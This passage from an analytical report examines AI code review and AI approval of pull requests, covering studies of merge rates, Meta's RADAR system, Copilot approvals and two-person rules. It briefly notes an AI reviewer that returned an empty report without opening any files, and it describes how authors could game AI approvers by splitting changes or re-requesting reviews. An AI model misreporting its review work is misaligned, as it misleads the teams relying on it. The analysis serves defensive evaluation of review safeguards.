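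Another approach is to compare what happens to changes after AI and human reviews. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) responds to claims such as one from Qodo, which sells an AI reviewer. Qodo claims that 80% of pull requests get no human comments when AI review is turned on. This figure is ambiguous because people might not comment either when the AI has handled the problems or when they have stopped looking for them.

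The researchers compared 2,456 pull requests from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests written by AI coding agents. Reviewers had commented on these pull requests without formally approving them or requesting improvements.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only automated reviewers | 281 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Automated reviewers and people | 999 | 63% | 19% | 18% |
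| Only people | 1,176 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

These merge rates are weak evidence for Chowdhury and colleagues' conclusion that AI reviewers can't effectively replace people, though the conclusion may be right. Nobody assigned reviewers at random, and people are more likely to comment on a change they might want. If no person comments on a pull request, the maintainers may not care about it, whatever the AI wrote.

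A merge also isn't necessarily a good outcome. If an AI reviewer finds a vulnerability and the author abandons the change, the review has worked, but the merge rate goes down. A reviewer that let every vulnerable change through could have a merge rate of 100%.

To find out why so many of these changes failed, the researchers measured the "signal ratio", the share of automated comments that counted as signal. They counted a comment as signal if it contained keywords about serious problems, such as crashes, changes that break other programs, or security vulnerabilities, or about important ones, such as poor performance or code that is hard to maintain. The ratio was 30% or less in 59 of the 98 pull requests that had only automated comments and closed without merging.

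Keyword matching is a crude way to judge a security review. A comment that "this now returns invoices belonging to other customers" describes a serious vulnerability but might not contain any of the listed words. The researchers checked the matches by hand, which removes irrelevant comments but doesn't recover useful ones that the keywords missed. The ratio is also unstable when a pull request has few comments, since a single comment can only give 0% or 100%.

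Chowdhury and colleagues argue that noisy comments contributed to the failures, but they measured signal only in the 98 failed pull requests. The 127 merged after only automated comments may have been just as noisy. The "AI reviewers" also included conventional scanners. The account that posts GitHub's security scanning results commented on 36 of the 98 pull requests, more than any other tool, while Copilot commented on 24.

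### How projects treat security changes written by AI

AI agents also write changes meant to improve security, such as adding a login check or replacing a component with a known vulnerability. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined how public projects handled 1,293 of these changes, also from AIDev. The researchers selected candidates by keyword and then read them to confirm that security was the main purpose.

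Projects merged 61.5% of the security changes that had been closed by the end of the study, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other changes. The security changes stayed open for a median of 3.9 hours, and the others for about seven minutes. The security changes also got an average of 2.5 comments, compared with 1.0 for the others. Siddiq and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people examine AI-written security changes more carefully.

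Much of the difference in merge rates disappears when the researchers compare changes with descriptions of similar length, which they use as a rough measure of size:

| Length of description | Security changes merged | Other changes merged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |
| All | 61.5% | 77.3% |

Projects merged changes with long descriptions far less often, whether or not the changes were related to security. Three-quarters of the security changes had long descriptions, compared with 29% of the others, which lowers the overall merge rate for security changes. Among changes with long descriptions, a gap of about 7 percentage points remains between the merge rates of security changes and others. This could reflect extra caution or differences in size that the word count doesn't capture.

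The difference in closing time between security changes and ordinary ones is also misleading, because the two groups had different mixes of agents. Codex wrote about 65% of all the changes but only about a fifth of the security ones, and projects closed its changes quickly, with a median of about one minute for ordinary changes and four minutes for security changes. For Copilot's changes, the medians were 12.9 and 18.3 hours. Security changes took longer for every agent, but usually by much less than the overall figures suggest.

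Four minutes is very little time to review a security change, though some developers may have read Codex's work before it opened the pull request. Others may not have read it at all. Agarwal and colleagues note in their overview of earlier research that most pull requests by AI agents get no review, and that AI reviewers' comments on them focus on style.

The same projects merged 79.2% of 634 human-written security changes, a rate 17.7 percentage points higher than for the agents' changes. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the gap partly to greater suspicion of AI, but they didn't match the human and agent changes by size or quality, so there may have been good reason to merge a smaller share of the agents' changes.

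None of these figures covers the changes that are easiest to overlook. Siddiq and colleagues included a change only if its main purpose was security. The invoice change, which its author described as a simpler lookup, would have been in the other group, where the typical change was closed within minutes.

Merging would be a useful sign of security if projects merged safe changes and rejected dangerous ones. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) provide data to check this. They ran Semgrep, a scanner that looks for dangerous code patterns, on projects before and after each of 675 security-related changes selected from AIDev. New warnings appeared after 104 of the changes.

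| Outcome | Changes | With new warnings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14.4%) |
| Rejected | 219 | 29 (13.2%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (23.5%) |

The counts in the last column are calculated from the percentages Rabbi and colleagues report for each agent. Merged changes were about as likely as rejected ones to introduce a warning, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points on the difference. Projects often rejected changes for reasons other than warnings, such as missing tests or an author who had stopped responding.

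A Semgrep warning doesn't prove that code is vulnerable. The most common type, at 36% of all warnings, concerned text-matching patterns that can make a program extremely slow on certain input, which some of those programs may never receive. Semgrep also finds few missing ownership checks, so some changes without warnings could be more dangerous than changes with warnings. But the merged changes didn't have noticeably fewer warnings than the rejected ones, as they should have if projects were reliably filtering out insecure code.

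## AI approval in place of a human reviewer

If an AI reviewer only comments, as Anthropic's does, a person still has to approve the change. Meta and GitHub now let AI give that approval, so their systems can merge changes that no human reviewer has read. A system at Meta that includes an AI reviewer has merged more than 331,000 changes, and since September 2026 GitHub's customers have been able to count Copilot's approval toward their merge requirements.

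### Meta's review backlog

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's reviewers had fallen behind. A shrinking share of changes got a review within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Over one year, the amount of code per human-merged change roughly doubled and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, so each developer was producing about three times as much code. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the rise in changes to AI agents.

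Other companies have the same problem. In a survey of 200 senior security and technology leaders by the security company ArmorCode, 40% named the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their most pressing software security challenge (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*).

Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which approves low-risk changes and sends the rest to people.

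### How RADAR selects changes

RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them, because different authors have to meet different conditions.

| Author | Default risk limit | Does an AI read each change? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional program that makes fixed edits | None | No | People approve the program in advance |
| Language model making bulk edits | Safest 20% | Yes | People approve the set-up in advance |
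| RACER, Meta's AI tool for routine coding jobs | Safest 20%, or 50% for trusted jobs | Yes | Clean record and a daily limit |
| Employee | Safest 5% | Yes | Suitable role and an on-call team |

Each RACER job, such as deleting unused code, has its own written prompt. A job qualifies only if it caused no production incidents (failures in Meta's live services) in the previous 60 days and people have rarely undone or rejected its changes. An employee qualifies if they work in software engineering or data, or made more than 10 changes in the past year.

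RADAR doesn't approve open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act (a US law on corporate financial reporting), or code that requires additional reviews. It also rejects employees' changes that involve certain files or contain a blocklisted phrase. Meta has permanently barred some RACER jobs because they caused incidents or target sensitive areas. Adams and colleagues don't say whether these rules cover all the code that handles logins, permissions or private data.

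A machine-learning model then predicts how likely the change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident, and ranks the change against others. The table gives the usual cut-offs, but each organisation within Meta can set its own. One organisation effectively skips the score for changes by bots and relies on the AI review.

The AI reviewer uses a language model to read the code itself and sort every edit into categories. RADAR can approve the change only if all the categories are safe, such as removing dead code, adding tests or logging, or reorganising code without changing what it does. The AI must also report confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any risk signal disqualifies the change, including a suspected bug, a large structural change, or a vulnerability such as SQL injection or a way around a login check. RADAR can also approve changes to what a program does if the AI judges them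 correct and low-risk.

Finally, automated checks on the code have to be in an acceptable state. A change approved by a bot then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it. An employee whose change passes can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets a stricter set of criteria, nobody has to review it.

### Why RADAR's changes cause fewer incidents

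By the time Adams and colleagues wrote their May 2026 paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents. They also closed faster. Adams and colleagues report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible as a reduction, but they may mean that changes reviewed by people took more than four times as long.

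The safety figures don't show how much the AI reviewer contributed, because Meta chose these changes for their low risk. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Even before any AI review, the flagged changes would cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest. With a cut-off at the safest half of changes, the risk model alone could produce RADAR's whole result. If that half caused 2% of all incidents, its incident rate would be one forty-ninth of the other half's.

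The rules for RACER jobs have the same effect more directly. Meta bars any job that has caused an incident in the past 60 days, so the remaining jobs already have a good record on the outcome the paper measures. Some of the code changes counted in the totals may also come from conventional programs whose edits no AI reads one by one. The results aren't broken down by author, so the AI's share can't be calculated.

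The two ratios also cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge. Some of those presumably went to human reviewers, and developers may have abandoned others. If none of them were ever merged, the changes RADAR did merge would account for every revert and incident among those it reviewed. Their incident rate would still be very good, at about one thirty-first that of other merged changes, but their revert rate would be much less impressive, at just over half.

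Meta later relaxed one of the risk limits from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that this didn't harm safety. But they report only one revert ratio and one incident ratio for the whole period, so readers can't tell whether the additional changes this allowed were riskier.

According to a footnote in the paper, experts at Meta examined every production incident from RADAR's changes and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of the causes. This is the paper's closest evidence on what human reviewers would have added, and it supports Meta's decision. However, the experts were judging their own company's system in hindsight, and the footnote doesn't give the number of incidents. A stronger test would randomly send some eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

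Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes at random, that its rules changed during the rollout, and that incidents and reverts don't capture every kind of harm. They also warn that other companies may have weaker testing or riskier changes. The paper does show that a large company can stop requiring human review for many changes without a large, visible increase in failures.

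### Vulnerabilities that cause no incident

The invoice change wouldn't make the website fail, so a similar change would count as a success under Meta's method until somebody found or exploited the flaw. If one in 10,000 of the changes RADAR merged contained a vulnerability, that would be about 33 vulnerable changes, and the incident rate might look the same.

The risk model has the same weakness. It learns mainly from changes that caused incidents, so it learns little about types of vulnerability that rarely cause them. Catching vulnerabilities therefore depends mostly on the exclusions and the AI reviewer. Adams and colleagues don't report the AI reviewer's recall on vulnerabilities, and they leave the rate of escaped defects to future research.

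### Copilot's approvals on GitHub

RADAR is an internal system designed around Meta's records. GitHub offers a simpler system to anyone with a paid Copilot plan. On September 1, 2026, GitHub introduced Copilot's approvals, which are off by default, and the assessment that now appears in every Copilot review.

According to GitHub, a company can keep Copilot's approvals off everywhere or leave the choice to its organisations, which can leave it to individual repositories. Within a repository, administrators choose the file paths that Copilot may approve. If the author pushes new edits, GitHub cancels Copilot's approval, and the author can request another review.

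Copilot's approval may cover files it hasn't read. GitHub's list of files that Copilot doesn't review includes dependency files, which specify the outside packages a program uses. An attacker can add a malicious package with a familiar-sounding name to these files. Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben* ("Copilot may now approve pull requests"), found nothing in GitHub's documentation about whether Copilot would approve a change that touches only dependency files. Cornelißen recommends trying such a change in a test repository and excluding dependency files from the paths Copilot may approve.

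The depth of the review behind an approval can also vary. A person requesting a Copilot review can choose its level of effort, overriding the repository's default. Someone changing login code could therefore request a Lite review. If the system that lets Copilot explore the rest of the project is unavailable, Copilot still produces a more limited review. GitHub's guide doesn't mention a minimum level of effort for an approval, but it advises teams to add a human review to Copilot's feedback.

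Changes that GitHub has made around the launch affect what an approval means:

- In late August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. If a team also lets Copilot approve them, AI could write, review and approve the same change.
- In October, GitHub made Balanced the default level of effort, so an ordinary review is now more thorough than Lite.
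- On November 6, GitHub added a way for users to report an assessment they disagree with. When Copilot reviews a pull request again, it now also collapses and then hides findings unrelated to the latest edits, so someone who reads only the newest review could overlook an earlier warning.
- On November 17, GitHub added optional detection of passwords and access keys that a change would expose.

GitHub doesn't seem to have published how many teams use Copilot's approvals or what happened to the changes it approved. GitHub's *Usage metrics API adds pull request review stages* (2026) introduced figures on how long each stage of review takes, but in that release the figures covered only human authors and human reviewers. Since November, GitHub has explicitly labelled Copilot's reviews in its data feed. Researchers could use these labels to find changes in public projects that only Copilot approved,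 then check which ones later needed a security fix.

### What a second approval is supposed to guarantee

A second approval gives someone other than the author a chance to notice a mistake. It also stops a dishonest employee, or an attacker who has stolen a developer's account, from changing the software alone.

An AI reviewer can catch mistakes, but it is a weaker safeguard against a person acting alone, because the same person can write the change, request the AI's approval and merge it. A human colleague might ask the supposed author about an unexpected change and discover that the account had been stolen. GitHub says Copilot doesn't see replies to its comments, so it can't discover this by asking.

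Many companies have promised customers or auditors that a second person checks every change, and they use GitHub's required approvals to keep that promise. Cornelißen points out that the rule only counts approvals, so a company that turns on Copilot approvals could break its promise while every change still satisfies the rule. Cornelißen advises companies to check whether their documents require "a second person" or only "an approval", and to ask their auditor before turning the feature on.

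Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework for protecting software from tampering, is explicit on this point. At its highest level for source code, SLSA's *Source* requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch, and it defines a trusted person as a human. Applied to AI, its rules give these results:

| Who submits the change | Who approves it | Meets the two-person rule? |
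|---|---|---|
| A person | Another person | Yes |
| A person | Only an AI | No |
| An AI agent | One person | No |
| An AI agent | Two people | Yes |
| An AI agent | Only an AI | No, unless the organisation grants an exception |

As the third row shows, one human approval isn't enough when a coding agent opens the pull request itself, because only one person has agreed to the change.

The exception in the last row lets an organisation allow a "trusted robot", such as a program that moves code between repositories, to merge changes that two people haven't reviewed. This seems to cover the robot's own contributions, not its approval of a person's code. SLSA also requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or codebase. Copilot's custom instructions may not count as part of its codebase, but an author who can edit them has much the same influence that this requirement is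 meant to prevent.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to organisations that handle card payments, leaves more room for AI. It requires a review of custom software before release, but according to guidance quoted on WithPCI, a website that reproduces the standard, the review may be manual, automated or both. An AI review could therefore count as an automated one.

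Stricter rules apply if a company uses manual reviews. According to the text on WithPCI, reviewers must then be "individuals other than the originating code author" who know about secure coding, and management must approve the change before release. An AI reviewer is hard to describe as an individual. The stated objective is also that nobody can bypass the manual review, but someone could do so if Copilot's approval satisfied the same GitHub rule as a colleague's.

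An organisation's own policy may be stricter than PCI DSS. Stanford UIT's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews Policy* requires review by individuals other than the author and, unlike PCI DSS, doesn't limit it to manual reviews. A university team that follows this policy would probably need to change the policy before letting Copilot replace a reviewer.

### When a human review adds little

The case for AI approval starts with how cursory human review can be. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 70% of human-reviewed pull requests got a silent approval. Cornelißen describes a bot that opens thirty routine updates a week until somebody starts approving them without reading, and argues that an AI that reads the diff is better than a person who doesn't. The argument is reasonable, but the example doesn't suit Copilot, because the bot's updates mostly change dependency files,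 which Copilot doesn't review.

Cornelißen's other examples are more convincing. Someone who maintains an internal tool alone has no colleague to review changes, and a team spread over three continents may wait a day for approval of a one-line change. An AI review is better than a required approval that the developer has turned off or bypassed.

AI approval can also free reviewers for changes where they are more useful. Suppose the earlier team has 1,000 changes, of which 20 are vulnerable, and a filter labels 600 of the 1,000 low-risk. An AI reviews every change. A person catches 30% of the vulnerabilities in the changes they review, and their misses are independent of the AI's. The last column gives the number of changes a person has to review to stop one vulnerability that the AI missed.

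| Group of changes | Vulnerable | AI's recall | Human reviews per extra vulnerability stopped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good filter, 600 low-risk | 3 | 50% | about 1,330 |
| Good filter, other 400 | 17 | 50% | about 160 |
| Poor filter, 600 low-risk | 10 | 10% | about 220 |
| Poor filter, other 400 | 10 | 50% | about 270 |

If each review takes equally long, reviewers using the good filter stop about eight times as many vulnerabilities per hour on the other 400 changes as they would on the low-risk ones, so the team gains a lot by moving them. With the poor filter, the low-risk group contains vulnerabilities that the AI is also bad at finding, so the team has moved its reviewers away from the changes where they would help most.

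The gain also depends on what reviewers do with the time they save. Adams and colleagues hope that RADAR shifts human attention to riskier changes, but they don't report whether people reviewed those changes more carefully. Reviewers might instead get through more of them. Developers could also learn less about each other's code, since they learn about it by reviewing it. Adams and colleagues consider this loss acceptable for now but expect that the tradeoff could change as automation spreads.

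### Dangerous changes that pass as routine

A filter as poor as the one in the example is a realistic worry because some vulnerabilities look exactly like low-risk changes. The invoice change is one line long, and a Meta engineer who wrote it might have a good record. Its description, "simplify invoice lookup", fits one of RADAR's safe categories, reorganising code without changing what it does. The AI reviewer would reject the change if it detected that any customer could now open any invoice. But in the Airbnb tests, Opus 4.7 sometimes returned an empty report on a small change without opening any files.

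Adding a line to a log is another safe category. In the registration experiment by Braz and colleagues, nearly everyone who wasn't given a security instruction missed a line that wrote unencrypted passwords to a log. RADAR's AI reviewer also treats exposed secrets as a risk signal, so it might catch such a line, but only if it recognised that the logged value contained a password.

Rules based on file paths have a similar weakness, because the danger of a change depends on what it does as well as where it is. Cornelißen suggests letting Copilot approve changes to documentation, translations and tests, but not to files for logins or payments. This is a sensible starting point, though it would still let Copilot approve the deletion of a test that checks whether customers can open each other's invoices. Meta is more cautious and keeps RACER jobs with "test" in their names out of RADAR so that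 bots don't change its test systems without human oversight.

Teams can also require specialists to review changes to the most sensitive files. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two reviews from the security team for any change to authentication files. The rule wouldn't help with the invoice change unless someone had already listed the invoice code as sensitive.

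Meta's risk model learned mostly from accidents, and an attacker who knows a risk filter's rules could exploit it by splitting the attack into short, tidy changes. An author can also keep requesting new reviews from Copilot. If an AI reviewer withheld approval from a vulnerable change 75% of the time and each review were independent, five requests would give the author a 76% chance of at least one approval. Repeated reviews by the same model tend to agree, so the real chance would be lower, but a human colleague would probably become suspicious well before the fifth request.

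This argument depends on a human reviewer doing better, which isn't certain. Chromium OS reviewers also missed most of the access-control flaws in that study. If people caught only 10% of the vulnerabilities in the poor filter's low-risk group, they would have to review about 670 changes to stop one more. Human review would then take a lot of work for each vulnerability caught, though it would still prevent a person from merging a change alone.

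Companies can measure how often a risk filter makes this mistake by replaying old changes, as Datadog did with changes linked to its past incidents. Meta could run the changes that introduced known vulnerabilities through RADAR and count how many it approves. A team on GitHub could do the same with Copilot in a private copy of its repository before turning on approvals.
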